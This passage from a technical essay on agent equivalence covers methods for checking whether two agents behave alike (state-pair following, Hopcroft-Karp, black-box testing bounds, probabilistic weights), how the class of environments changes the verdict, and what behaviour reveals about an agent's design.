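| 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 and 2 | 2/3 + (0 − 2/3)/4 = 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 and 2 | 1/2 + (1 − 1/2)/5 = 3/5 |

Ostwald and colleagues prove the theorem by the same kind of induction. They also compare the two learners' values for the buttons numerically and find them equal to within 10⁻⁵. This mainly checks the code, since the theorem holds exactly. In principle, a rounding error could push one estimate just above 1/2 when the counts are tied. The learners would then press different buttons, but the error would be too small to detect with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ on the values.

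The theorem covers every history of presses and rewards, including those the learners could never produce themselves. This goes further than traditional equivalence. The researchers need the wider scope because their model of a human participant adds occasional slips, in which the person decides on one button but presses the other. After a slip, a learner is in a history that its own policy rules out.

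The two learners are equal up to renaming, at least on the memory states they can reach. They cannot be behaviourally equivalent, because their memory spaces differ. The Rescorla-Wagner learner must store n as well as s, because its learning rate depends on n. Its estimate is 1/2 in both rounds 1 and 3 of the table, but the same result moves it to 2/3 in round 1 and to 3/5 in round 3. The renaming works because the pair (s, n) determines the counts, which are (n + 2)s and (n + 2)(1 − s), and the counts determine the pair.

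Neither learner is the smallest machine with this behaviour. Both press button 1 exactly when the first count is larger than the second, so an agent that stores only the difference between the counts presses the same buttons. This agent starts rounds 1 and 3 in the same memory state. It is input-output equivalent to the two learners but not equal to them up to renaming. It also could not report an estimate of p, since a difference of 1 could correspond to 2/3 or 3/5.

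Ostwald and colleagues used the task to study how people learn. Sixty participants each played ten blocks, and the researchers compared the Bayesian learner with a Rescorla-Wagner learner whose rate stays constant. The Bayesian learner fit 44 participants better, and the constant-rate learner fit the other 16 better. The learner with the shrinking rate predicts the same presses as the Bayesian learner, so this result is not evidence that people carry out Bayesian calculations. On this task, an error-correcting rule and a counter are enough to reproduce the Bayesian learner's behaviour. The researchers point out that this also weakens a common objection to Bayesian theories, that the calculations are too complex for the mind.

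Constant-rate learners can be impossible to tell apart too. If the rate is above 1/2, the latest result alone decides the next press, because the estimate is always above 1/2 after r = 1 and always below it after r = 0. Such a learner repeats a press that earned a reward and switches after one that did not, which takes one bit of memory. Learners with rates of 0.6 and 0.9 are therefore input-output equivalent, and no amount of data on button presses could separate them, although their estimates differ after every result. When Ostwald and colleagues simulated learners with known rates and tried to recover the rates from the presses, they got roughly the same value for all true rates above 1/2.

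## How to check whether two agents are equivalent

The proof that the Bayesian and Rescorla-Wagner learners always agree relies on knowing both update rules. Someone who can only watch the button presses has much less information. What a checker can establish about two agents depends on how much of them the checker can see and whether their memory is finite.

Behavioural equivalence is easiest to check between deterministic agents with known tables and a shared, finite memory space. The entry-by-entry test then takes |M| comparisons of actions and |M||Ω| comparisons of memory entries. For agents with 10 memory states, 4 actions and 5 observations, that is 60 comparisons, although each update table has 200 entries. A checker who can load any state into an agent's memory and read the memory afterwards does not need the tables. Fifty one-round runs of each agent, one for each pair of memory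 state and observation, reveal all 60 values.

### Following pairs of states

If two agents have different memories, their entries can't be compared one by one. The checker instead tests whether the agents are input-output equivalent, which for deterministic agents means that they take the same action after every sequence of observations. There are infinitely many such sequences, but two finite agents can only be in finitely many pairs of states, so the checker can follow the pairs instead. *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages* (Almeida, Moreira and Reis, 2009) describes this method for automata that accept or reject their input. For agents, the method compares actions instead of acceptance and works as follows.

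1. Start a list with the pair of starting memories.
2. Take a pair from the list that you have not yet examined. If its two states choose different actions, stop: the agents are not equivalent.
3. Otherwise, look up where each observation takes the two agents, and add every resulting pair that is not yet on the list.
4. If you have examined every pair on the list without finding a difference, the agents are equivalent.

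The method always finishes, because there are at most |M₁||M₂| pairs. It gives the right answer because the list ends up containing exactly the pairs that some sequence of observations leads to. If a sequence made the agents act differently, the pair at its end would be on the list.

One example pair is the copying agent started at 0 and its renamed version started at 1. The renamed version stores the opposite of each observation and plays the opposite of its stored bit.

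| Pair (copying, renamed) | Actions | Next pair if o = 0 | Next pair if o = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 and 0 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

After two pairs, there are no new ones to add to the list, so the agents are equivalent. If both start at 0, they are not equivalent, because in the first pair the copying agent plays 0 and the renamed agent plays 1.

A bisimulation is a set of pairs of states in which the two states in each pair choose the same action and every observation leads them to a pair that is also in the set. *Kleene Algebra* (2025) explains that two states of deterministic automata behave alike exactly when some bisimulation contains them as a pair.

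The finished list also distinguishes between two of the notions in the previous section. If each state appears in only one pair, the list is a one-to-one matching, and the agents are equal on reachable memory. For the recorder and the eraser, both started at 0, the list is (0, 0) and (1, 0). The eraser's state 0 appears in both pairs, so this list is not one-to-one.

### Merging states and minimising

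Following pairs can take longer than necessary. Suppose one agent cycles through three memory states and another through four, and both always play 0. They return to their starting pair only after 12 rounds, so the list has 12 pairs. Many of these comparisons are redundant, because once the checker has paired state x with y, and y with z, it doesn't need to examine x and z separately.

Hopcroft and Karp used this observation in *A Linear Algorithm for Testing Equivalence of Finite Automata* (1971). Their algorithm starts by putting each memory state of both agents in its own group. When it reaches a pair whose states are in different groups, it merges the groups and goes on to the pairs that follow from that pair. It skips any pair whose states are already in the same group. At the end, the agents are equivalent if all the states in each group produce the same action.

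Each merge reduces the number of groups by one, so there can be at most |M₁| + |M₂| − 1 merges. The two cycles have seven states in total, and six merges put them all in a single group. For two agents with 1,000 states each, the limit is 1,999 merges, compared with a million pairs.

Hopcroft and Karp give a running time proportional to the number of states of the larger machine times the number of possible inputs. Almeida and colleagues call the algorithm "almost linear" because keeping track of the groups adds a factor that grows with the number of states but stays at 4 or below for any practical size. They also improve the algorithm by comparing actions as soon as a pair comes up, instead of after all merging is done. This helps most when the agents differ, since the first pair may already have different actions.

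Another option is to reduce each agent to its smallest machine and compare the results. The best known method for this takes time proportional to kn log n, for n states and k possible observations, so it is slower for a single pair of agents. It is more useful for a large collection. If you number the states of each smallest machine in the order you first reach them, always trying the observations in the same order, equivalent agents will have identical tables. A computer can then sort a hundred agents into classes by minimising each one once, instead of running 4,950 pairwise comparisons.

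### Testing from outside, with a limit on memory

Now suppose that the checker cannot look inside the agents and can only take the place of the environment, sending observations and watching the actions. The checker can still determine whether two deterministic agents are input-output equivalent if it knows that they have at most n₁ and n₂ memory states. If the agents ever act differently, they do so after some sequence of at most n₁ + n₂ − 2 observations.

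To see why, put the states of both agents in one pool and sort them into finer and finer groups.

1. At first, put two states in the same group if they choose the same action. If this gives only one group, every state chooses the same action and the agents are equivalent. Otherwise there are at least two groups.
2. In each round of sorting, separate two states of a group if some observation leads them to different groups. After k rounds, two states are still together exactly when no sequence of up to k observations makes them act differently.
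3. If a round separates nothing, the next round would start from the same groups and separate nothing either, so the sorting is finished.
4. Every round before that adds at least one group. There are at least two groups at the start and never more than n₁ + n₂, so there are at most n₁ + n₂ − 2 such rounds.

The bound cannot be improved, even for agents with one bit of memory. The copying agent and a parity agent are an example. The parity agent also plays its memory bit but stores o XOR m, so it plays 1 whenever it has observed an odd number of 1s. Both agents start at 0. The copying agent's states are c0 and c1, and the parity agent's are p0 and p1.

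| Observations allowed | Groups |
|---|---|
| 0 | {c0, p0} and {c1, p1} |
| 1 | {c0, p0}, {c1} and {p1} |
| 2 | {c0}, {p0}, {c1} and {p1} |

The starting states c0 and p0 separate only in the last row. No single observation reveals the difference, but after two 1s the copying agent plays 1 and the parity agent plays 0. Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues (2011), in *Remarks on Separating Words*, note that the bound is the best possible for machines of any size. They contrast it with the bound of n₁n₂ − 1 obtained by following pairs of states. For two agents with 10 states each, following pairs gives 99 instead of 18.

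The bound assumes that the agents act before receiving their first observation. If the action also depends on the current observation, as in a Mealy machine, the checker must send one observation before it has any actions to sort the states by, so the bound rises to n₁ + n₂ − 1.

Edward Moore, after whom Moore machines are named, began this line of work with his 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines*. The paper examines what an experimenter can learn about a machine from its inputs and outputs alone, using thought experiments ("Gedanken-experiments"). A checker who tries every sequence of the required length needs |Ω| to the power n₁ + n₂ − 2 of them. That is only 4 for the copying and parity agents, but 5¹⁸, or about 3.8 trillion, for two agents with 10 memory states each and 5 possible observations.

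To run more than one sequence, the tester must also be able to return the agents to their starting memory. For example, if an agent stores its first observation and plays it forever, a single run can show how it responds to a first observation of 0 or of 1, but not both. Soucha (2019), in *Testing and Active Learning of Resettable Finite-State Machines*, therefore explicitly assumes that the tester can reliably reset the machine on request. This is usually easy for a program on one's own computer, but may be impossible for an agent that someone else operates and that keeps its memory between conversations.

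### Fewer tests when one table is known

The checker often knows one of the agents, for example when the other is a rewritten version of it. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, review how this reduces the testing needed. If the known machine has n states and the unknown one has at most n + k, then for a fixed k the tests needed grow only polynomially with the size of the known machine. Vasilevskii and Chow independently found such tests. The tests bring the unknown machine to where each known state should be, apply every short sequence of inputs from there in case there are extra states nearby, and finish with sequences that tell the known states apart.

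The number of tests still grows exponentially in k, and no choice of tests can avoid this. Moore's example was a combination lock. Such an agent might play 0 until its first 20 observations match a secret 20-bit code, and play 1 from then on. It needs only 22 memory states, one for each number of correct bits from 0 to 20 and one for failure. But there are 1,048,576 possible codes, and a checker who skips one cannot tell the agent with that code from an agent that always plays 0.

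A small k is also hard to justify in practice. Vaandrager and Melse point out that adding one yes-or-no variable to a program can double its number of states. They propose assuming instead that every state of the unknown machine can be reached by one of a chosen set of standard sequences followed by a few additional inputs. The number of extra states this permits grows exponentially with the number of additional inputs. Two established test methods still catch every fault under this assumption, while three others can miss some. The lock satisfies the assumption only if one allows 20 additional inputs, which would again mean trying every code.

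### Testing from outside, with no limit on memory

Without a limit on the agents' memory, no finite set of tests can establish equivalence. Vaandrager and Melse give the standard argument. Let N be the length of the longest test. A counting agent could act like the copying agent until it has received N observations, and from then on play the opposite of its latest observation. It would pass every test without being equivalent to the copying agent. Counting to a million would take only 20 bits of memory in addition to the one it copies into.

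A single difference in a test proves that two deterministic agents are not equivalent, but even a million identical runs don't prove that they are, because the agents might still differ in a longer run.

*Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* describes Gold's 1972 result that experimenters can still identify a machine in finite time if they can reset it and know how many states it has. If they can reset it but don't know the number of states, they can identify it in the limit, which means that their best guess eventually becomes right and stays right, but they cannot know when that has happened. An experimenter who has tested a counting agent for fewer than N rounds will be confident in a wrong guess.

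### When the agents are arbitrary programs

Reading the agents' source code does not always help. If an agent can be any program, with unlimited memory, then no general procedure can decide whether two agents are equivalent.

Suppose two agents each have a whole number as memory, which starts at 0 and goes up by 1 every round, whatever they observe. One, the idle agent, always plays 0. The other, the searching agent, has a statement of first-order logic, the standard formal language for mathematical reasoning, and a fixed ordering of all possible texts. When its memory is m, it checks whether any of the first m texts is a proof of the statement. It plays 1 if one is and 0 otherwise. Checking a proof is mechanical, so every round takes a finite time.

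The agents have the same memory space and update rule, so they are behaviourally equivalent exactly if their policies agree, which is the case exactly if the statement has no proof. They are also input-output equivalent exactly if the statement has no proof. A procedure that could decide either kind of equivalence for all pairs of programs could therefore also decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for every statement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* recounts that he introduced his machines in order to prove it.

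Real computers have finite memory, so following pairs of states would work in principle for any program they run. But a program with one megabyte of memory can have 2^8,000,000 memory states, a number with about 2.4 million digits. The finite methods are useless at that size unless the program reaches only a tiny fraction of those states.

Because equivalence is undecidable, no method works for every pair of programs, but it can still be possible to settle a particular pair, even one with infinitely many states. For the two learners in the previous section, the renaming that turns one learner's memory into the other's gives an infinite bisimulation, and the induction in the proof replaces the step-by-step examination of the list. In general, no computer can find such a bisimulation or determine that there is none.

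### Agents that act at random

If random agents share a finite memory space and their tables are known, the check is as easy as before. One compares the products π(a | m) × U(m′ | m, a, o), entry by entry. With different memories, following pairs of states no longer works, because agents can put their randomness in different places. Compare two agents that both play 0 in the first round and then a fair coin toss in every later round:

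- The late tosser has memory states "first" and "later", and tosses its coin when it is time to act.
- The early tosser has memory states 0 and 1. It tosses its coin one round ahead, stores the result, and then plays it.

The early tosser and the late tosser produce each history with the same probability. But no state of the early tosser acts like the late tosser's state "later", because each of the early tosser's states always plays one fixed action.

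We can check equivalence by tracking the weights w(m) from the previous section, one for each memory state, which sum to P(h). The agents are equivalent if and only if their sums are equal for every history h. Neither tosser uses its observations, so here we only need to record actions in each history.

| Actions so far | Late tosser (first, later) | Early tosser (0, 1) | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
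| none | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 and 1 |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0, then 0 | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 0, then 1 | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The last two rows are half the second row, and the third row is all zeros. The weights after another round depend linearly on the current weights, so everything that follows the last two rows is half of what follows the second, and only zeros follow the third. There is no need to compute more rows. All the sums agree, so the agents are equivalent.

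In general, the checker combines the weights of both agents into a single row of n₁ + n₂ numbers and extends only those rows that are not linear combinations of earlier ones. There are at most n₁ + n₂ such rows, because they are linearly independent. If the two sums agree for each of these rows, they agree for all linear combinations of them, and hence for every history. With 10 memory states per agent, 4 actions and 5 observations, the checker computes at most 20 × 4 × 5 = 400 extensions.

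Tzeng (1992), in *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for the Equivalence of Probabilistic Automata*, showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time. *On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata* traces the result to work by Schützenberger. Rounding errors can make it hard to decide whether a row is exactly a combination of others. Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, in *Language Equivalence for Probabilistic Automata*, tested implementations that account for this and added a randomised algorithm whose error probability the user can make as small as desired.

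From outside, the checker cannot observe P(h) and has to estimate it by resetting the agent and sending it the same observations many times. Detecting a small difference takes many runs. Suppose two agents play their memory bit, but one plays the opposite by mistake in 1% of rounds and the other in 1.1%. The checker needs about 83,000 rounds from each agent before the difference between the two rates is twice its standard error.

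A difference between two samples could be due to chance, so it does not prove that the agents differ, but more runs can make chance as improbable an explanation as one likes. Samples that agree only limit how large a difference between the agents can be. For example, if an action never occurs in 3,000 runs with the same observations, one can be 95% confident that its probability given those observations is below about 0.1%.

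Knowing the number of memory states removes only part of this uncertainty. It limits the length of the sequences the checker has to try, since the rows of weights imply that any difference shows up within n₁ + n₂ − 1 rounds. But the difference can be arbitrarily small. An agent with a single memory state might always play 0, or it might play 1 once in a billion rounds on average, and no fixed number of runs can rule out every difference this small or smaller.

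## How the choice of environments changes the verdict

Every check in the previous section compares agents over all ordinary environments, but the same two agents can be equivalent over one class of environments and not over another. If a robot works in only one warehouse, its replacement has to match it only there. The replacement for a robot whose operator sometimes takes over the controls has to match it in situations that Wilson's definition leaves out.

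### Agents as rows, environments as columns

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) provides the tools to make this dependence exact. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for an agent, a set of possible environments, and a function that gives the outcome of each combination. One can write it as a table with a row for each option, a column for each environment and an outcome in each cell.

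Behavioural equivalence can be defined using a table with a row for each agent (π, U) and a column for each combination of environment and starting pair (m, s). Each cell contains the result of one round, (m′, s′, r). Two agents are behaviourally equivalent exactly when their rows are identical.

Deleting all duplicate rows and columns gives the table's biextensional collapse. It makes no difference whether we start with the rows or the columns, because if two columns differ in some row, one copy of that row always remains.

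The card environment is enough to separate any two agents that are not equivalent. For example, with one bit each for memory, action and observation, there are 1,024 agents and the card has four states. Two starting memories and four starting cards make eight columns. The round overwrites the card's second field, so that field's starting value has no effect and every column has a duplicate. The collapse therefore has four columns, one for each pair of m and o, and 64 rows, one for each class of agents. Each cell shows the new memory and the action, so the rows are the 64 process functions for these sets, written out as tables.

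### Adding and removing columns

If two agents behave the same in every environment in a set, they also behave the same in any subset of those environments. Removing environments can therefore merge classes of equivalent agents but never split one, and adding them has the opposite effect.

In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, someone can ask for chocolate or not, and what they get depends on which snacks are available.

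| | Only oranges | Only apples | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| Don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

The two rows differ. If we assume there is no chocolate, only the first two columns remain, and the rows become identical. Adding back either of the other columns makes them differ again.

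Adding a column does not always split a class. If the existing cells of a row determine the new cell, duplicate rows remain duplicates.

### Recording less about the outcome

The verdict also depends on what the cells record. If a function replaces every outcome with a less detailed one, equal outcomes stay equal and different outcomes may become equal, so classes can merge but never split. Garrabrant and colleagues replace each snack with how much the person enjoys it, which is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. The two columns with only fruit then become duplicates, and so do the two with chocolate. The rows still differ, but they would merge too if the person enjoyed all three snacks equally.

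For agents on one bit, leaving out the memory has a large effect.

| What each cell records | Classes |
|---|---|
| One round: new memory, hidden state and reward | 64 |
| Whole run: all hidden states and rewards, no memory | 34 |
| One round: hidden state and reward, no memory | 4 |

The last line has one class for each policy, because a single round without the memory shows only the action. In longer runs, half of the 64 classes merge into two, one for each action, because their policies ignore the bit. The other 32 stay separate, because the next action reveals what the agent stored.

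Whether two of an agent's options count as equivalent can depend on whether the outcome includes the agent's thoughts. Garrabrant's 2020 post *Biextensional Equivalence* discusses an agent that makes two choices, which colour to think about (green or red) and whether to take a walk or remain at home. Its environment is either safe or has bears. The table of outcomes has a row for each of the agent's four options and a column for each of the two environments. If the outcome includes the thought, all eight outcomes are different, so no two rows are the same. If the outcome leaves out the thought, there are only four different outcomes. Walking while thinking about green then has the same row as walking while thinking about red, the same is true of staying home, and the table collapses to two rows.

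These two tables are not biextensionally equivalent, as a reply under the post explains. Biextensional equivalence allows copying rows and columns and deleting duplicates, but not changing what is in the cells. A later post, *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, treats such pairs as a refined and a coarse model of the same situation.

Including the memory clause in Wilson's definition amounts to choosing the refined model. The recorder and the eraser then differ in the same way as the two walkers, whereas they would be duplicates without the clause.

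### Only what one environment can produce

Baltieri and colleagues use support-restricted models to describe an agent and an environment that are already paired, and compare behaviour only on continuations that the pairing can produce. For an agent, these are the observations that the environment can return. Any other observation makes the model output a failure symbol and enter a "sink" state, which it never leaves.

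Restriction can make an infinite model finite, as it does for the hidden-bit environment from an earlier section. The unrestricted model needs infinitely many states only because it has to cover arbitrarily long series of holds, in which the agent leaves the bit alone.

The controller paired with it resets the bit at random, holds it once, holds it a second time if the reading after the first hold was 1, and then resets it again. If the readings are wrong 10% of the time, only five situations occur:

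- the controller is about to reset, which makes the current belief irrelevant;
- it is about to hold for the first time, with a belief of 90% or 10% that the bit is 1;
- it is about to hold for the second time, with a belief of about 99% or 50%.

The restricted model of the environment has six states, including the sink. The agent's model has three states before the restriction and the same three plus a sink afterwards. It gets no smaller because a noisy sensor can return any sequence of readings.

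Agents that behave differently in one environment can behave identically in a less varied one. The copying agent and the parity agent, which stores o XOR m, act differently after two 1s. If both start at 0 and the light always shows 0, they play 0 forever, and their restricted models are identical. A designer could swap them in that environment, but would have to check again if the light's behaviour changed. Baltieri and colleagues point out a similar risk when a compact model is learned from recorded runs. The model may describe only how that policy and that environment interact, and provide little information about how the environment would respond to other actions.

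### Environments that simulate the agent

Alexander and colleagues instead add more environments. In their set-up, an ordinary environment takes the history so far and returns the next observation and reward. An extended environment also takes the agent as an input, so it can simulate the agent on any history and base its response on what the agent would do there. They compare this to an obstacle course with no button, where spikes appear if you would have stepped on a button had there been one.

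This is enough to separate the two traditionally equivalent agents described earlier, which always take action a except that the second takes b after one impossible history, h. Consider an extended environment that does the following in every round:

1. It simulates the agent on h, whatever has really happened.
2. If the simulated agent takes a, the environment pays 1.
3. If the simulated agent takes b, the environment pays 0.

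Both agents take a in every real round, but the first earns 1 per round and the second earns 0.

An extended environment can also distinguish the copying and cancelling agents, even though they are behaviourally equivalent. Suppose it simulates both, starting from memory 0, on a history in which the action was 1 and the observation was 0. Neither agent would have played 1 from memory 0, so the simulation uses an entry of the update rule that is never used in ordinary interaction. The copying agent stores 0 and would play 0 next, while the cancelling agent stores 0 XOR 1 XOR 0 = 1 and would play 1. The environment can therefore give the copying agent a reward of 1 per round and the cancelling agent a reward of 0.

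Wilson's definition separates the recorder from the eraser because it counts memory as part of the outcome. Alexander and colleagues leave memory out, and both agents play 0 after every history, possible or not, so no extended environment separates them. Extended environments do separate another pair that Wilson's definition merges, so neither relation is simply a stricter version of the other.

Many extended environments also leave traditional equivalence classes intact. In one called Tempting Button, a quarter of the rooms have a button, and the agent earns 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for ignoring it. In a room without a button, the agent earns 1 if it would have ignored a button there and loses 1 if it would have pushed one. An agent that never pushes averages 0.5 per room, and one that always pushes averages −0.5. Four standard learning algorithms did poorly, averaging between −0.50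 and −0.24 over 100,000 steps. Two traditionally equivalent agents must still earn the same here, because the simulation uses the agent's real history with only the latest observation changed. Every action in that history is the agent's own, so the history is possible and traditional equivalence already covers it.

An extended environment can distinguish traditionally equivalent agents only by simulating them on a history that contains an action they would not have taken.

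### The reality check

Alexander and colleagues also describe a transformation that changes only what an agent does after impossible histories. The transformed agent, called the "reality check" of the original, first checks whether the original would have taken every action in the history. If so, it acts as the original would. Otherwise it repeats its first action forever.

A transformed agent is always traditionally equivalent to the original, because the two act alike on every possible history. If two agents are traditionally equivalent, their reality checks are the same function, so no extended environment can distinguish those reality checks. This is because the two agents have the same possible histories and act alike on them, and their reality checks respond to all other histories with the same first action. The transformation therefore picks one standard representative from each traditional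 class, much as copying the used entries into the unused ones does for Wilson's classes.

To test whether the transformation affects rewards, Alexander and colleagues ran seven agents and their reality checks in 25 extended environments. They also ran them in a copy of each environment with all rewards multiplied by −1, so that an agent that ignores its surroundings would score 0 overall. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, and they repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

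| Agent | Original score | Score with reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0 | 0 |
| Constant action | 0 | 0 |
| Simple rule: avoid any action that was ever punished after the same observation | 0.757 | 0.715 |
| Q-learner, which keeps a table of action values | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 |

DQN, A2C and PPO are standard learning algorithms that use neural networks. All four learners designed for ordinary environments improved. The smallest gain, for A2C, was about three times its standard error. The transformation would have changed nothing in ordinary environments.

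One of the 25 environments shows why the reality check can help. It gives a reward of 1 if the agent acts as it would have acted had all its past rewards been 0, and −1 otherwise. A learner's actions depend on its rewards, so the history with zeros soon becomes one that the learner could not have produced. From then on, the simulated reality check always repeats its first action. The environment therefore rewards that action and punishes all others, which a Q-learner can easily learn.

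These scores depend on the choice of environments. Alexander and colleagues chose theirs for being interesting, without trying to make the set representative. They acknowledge that an environment could be built to punish the reality check, for example whenever a simulation of it freezes. They consider such environments contrived and conjecture that the reality check helps on average, but 25 hand-picked environments are weak evidence for that.

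### When someone replaces the agent's action

Unused entries can also matter without any simulation. Suppose an operator can override the agent, so the environment receives a different action from the one the policy picked. What happens next depends on which of the two actions goes into the update rule.

Take memory 0, so that both the copying and the cancelling agent intend to play 0, and let the operator play 1 instead.

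| Action that the update rule receives | Copying agent stores | Cancelling agent stores |
|---|---|---|
| Intended action, 0 | o | o XOR 0 XOR 0 = o |
| Executed action, 1 | o | o XOR 1 XOR 0 = the opposite of o |

The agents remain equivalent if the update rule receives the intended action, but if it receives the executed action, they store opposite bits and their next actions differ.

On the button machine from the first section, this puts the cancelling agent one round behind. With the machine at stage 0, the operator presses the wrong button, 1, and the light shows 0. The copying agent stores 0 and earns 1, 2 and 3 in the next three rounds. The cancelling agent stores 1, presses the wrong button itself, and earns 0, 1 and 2.

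We can describe the operator with a function X, where X(a, s) is the action that reaches the environment when the agent intends a. If the update rule receives the intended action, the new memory is

U(m, π(m), O(X(π(m), s), s)).

The operator is then part of an ordinary environment with the observation function O(X(a, s), s), and the same substitution works for T and R. Such overrides add no new columns, so Wilson's definition already covers them.

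If the update rule receives the executed action, the new memory is

U(m, X(π(m), s), O(X(π(m), s), s)).

If the operator can substitute any action in any round, or leave the agent alone, any entry in the update table can be used, so two agents are equivalent only if their policies and entire update tables are identical. In the one-bit case, the 64 classes split into 1,024, with one agent in each.

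Wilson describes the update as depending on the "chosen action", and nothing in that set-up replaces the chosen action with another. When the action can be replaced, recording the intended one can give an agent false beliefs. For example, suppose an agent in the single-agent tiger problem has a belief of 50% that the tiger is on the left. The agent intends to listen, but an operator opens a door instead, which moves the tiger to a random side. If the next sound comes from the left and the update rule receives "listen", the belief rises to 85%, although the sound carries no information about where the tiger is now. If the rule receives "open", the belief correctly stays at 50%.

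The reduced belief rule ignores the action, so it makes this mistake whichever action it receives. Replacing a full rule with its standard representative is therefore safe only if nobody overrides the agent or the agent would have recorded its intended action anyway.

### Which class to use

The best argument for keeping Wilson's class is that widening it soon makes equivalence useless to a designer. One environment in the library of Alexander and colleagues uses a debugger to count the steps the agent's program takes to choose an action, and rewards fast responses. If such environments are allowed, making a program faster changes its behaviour, and hardly any two programs are equivalent.

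Alexander and colleagues suggest an evolutionary argument for wider classes of environments. Organisms often deal with relatives that behave much as they do, so their surroundings respond roughly to their own decision-making. In one of the environments, the agent has to feed a baby that is a copy of itself. But this argument supports letting environments simulate the agent more than it supports distinguishing between traditionally equivalent agents. The simulated baby chooses its own actions, so its history is one the agent could have produced, and traditionally equivalent agents would raise it identically.

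Replaced actions are a stronger reason to widen the class of environments. Operators do take over machines, and anyone who can edit the transcript that a language-model agent reads can insert an action the model never chose. Where this can happen and the agent records executed actions, the comparison should include the entries that those actions would use. In other cases, Wilson's class is wide enough, and adding the rest of the extended environments would mostly rule out harmless rewrites.

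### Environments that no agent can tell apart

Duplicate columns raise the opposite question of when two environments count as the same. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) calls two environments equivalent if, under any given policy, each history has the same probability in both.

In Armstrong's example, an agent chooses once between two actions, each with two possible outcomes. We can picture a machine with two buttons that each show red or green. In one version, each button has its own fair coin toss. In the other, a single toss before the game decides both buttons, so both would show the same colour. A player who gets one press sees red half the time in either version, so the environments are equivalent.

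Two players who could press different buttons on the same machine, with the same coin tosses, might learn more than one player could. They would see different colours half the time if each button had its own toss, but never if a single toss decided both. Armstrong calls environments counterfactually equivalent if even several agents that share the same random outcomes cannot tell them apart. By this stricter definition, the two machines are not equivalent.

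Armstrong proves that for any fixed number of rounds, every environment with finitely many states, actions and observations is counterfactually equivalent to one in which only the starting state is random. The construction makes all the coin tosses in advance and stores the results in the hidden state. For the machine with separate tosses, this general construction uses about 488 million states, although eight are enough.

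Wilson's definition uses only deterministic environments, but adding all the random ones would not change any equivalence class of deterministic agents. Each cell in a random environment's column is a weighted average of the cells in that row for deterministic environments, so two rows that match in every deterministic column also match in the random one.

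## What equivalence settles about an agent's design

For a given class of environments, an agent's behaviour determines one of its properties exactly when all equivalent agents have the same value for that property. A designer can then find the value by examining any one of them. If two equivalent agents differ in the property, their behaviour in those environments isn't enough to tell which value each has.

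### Applying the rule

Return passes this test, because equivalent agents earn the same rewards in every round. So does regret, the gap between the best return any agent could earn in an environment and the return this agent earns there. The best return depends only on the environment, and equivalent agents earn the same return. An agent's trajectories also pass, so two equivalent agents cannot differ in how much they explore or how much risk they take in the same environment from the same start.

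Equivalence does not settle an agent's running time. Only a program that computes the agent's pair of functions has a running time, and for every such program there is a slower one that does each calculation twice. Equivalence does not settle the length of an agent's description either, since "o XOR a XOR m" is longer than "o".

Equivalent agents can also differ in how easy they are to modify. If a programmer switches the copying and cancelling agents to π(m) = 1 − m but still wants them to store the observation, the copying agent needs no further changes, but the programmer must correct four previously unused entries in the cancelling agent.

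Some properties depend on which notion of equivalence defines the class.

| Property | Same for all behaviourally equivalent agents? | Same for all input-output equivalent agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Return, regret, actions taken | yes | yes |
| Memory state after each round | yes | no |
| Number of memory states | yes | no |
| Unused entries | no | no |
| Running time, length of description | no | no |
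| Behaviour after someone edits the policy | no | no |
| Shortest description in the class | yes | yes |

The last row passes because a minimum over the whole class belongs to the class and not to any one member. For the copying and cancelling agents, the shortest formula for the update rule is "o". Every rule in their class depends on the observation, so no formula can leave it out. The cancelling agent's own formula is longer, but the shortest formula in its class is still "o". (The comparison needs a fixed language, since another language might have a single symbol for the cancelling rule.)

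Equivalence can settle a property that no procedure can compute. For example, all equivalent agents share the same shortest program in their class, if ties are broken by taking the alphabetically first. If a procedure could find that program for any agent, we could test whether two agents are equivalent by running the procedure on both and comparing the results. No procedure can decide equivalence for arbitrary programs, so this procedure cannot exist.

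### Does agent-like behaviour need an agent inside?

Besides how an agent performs, designers often want to know whether it has a model of its surroundings, whether it plans, and what it is trying to achieve. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and acknowledged that neither term had a clear definition. Roughly, an agent-like architecture has a world model and a goal, and searches for outputs that lead to the goal according to the model. *Agent structure problem*, a page by the research group Dovetail, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure.

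The standard counterexample is a lookup table, which lists an action for every possible sequence of observations. For a limited number of rounds, a table can reproduce the behaviour of any deterministic agent without modelling or planning anything. To be input-output equivalent to the copying agent over 20 rounds, it needs a row for each sequence of up to 19 bits, or 1,048,575 rows. If a planning agent and a table can share a class, the rule implies that behaviour alone does not settle whether an agent plans.

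The philosophical source of this example is *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981), which describes a machine designed to pass a one-hour typed conversation with a human judge. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, and a team of programmers lists all those in which one side's replies are sensible. Whenever the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints its next sentence. The machine is possible in principle but could not be built in practice. Even if the judge had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each of 30 turns, the programmers would have to prepare for 10⁹⁰ conversations. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies is that of the programmers.

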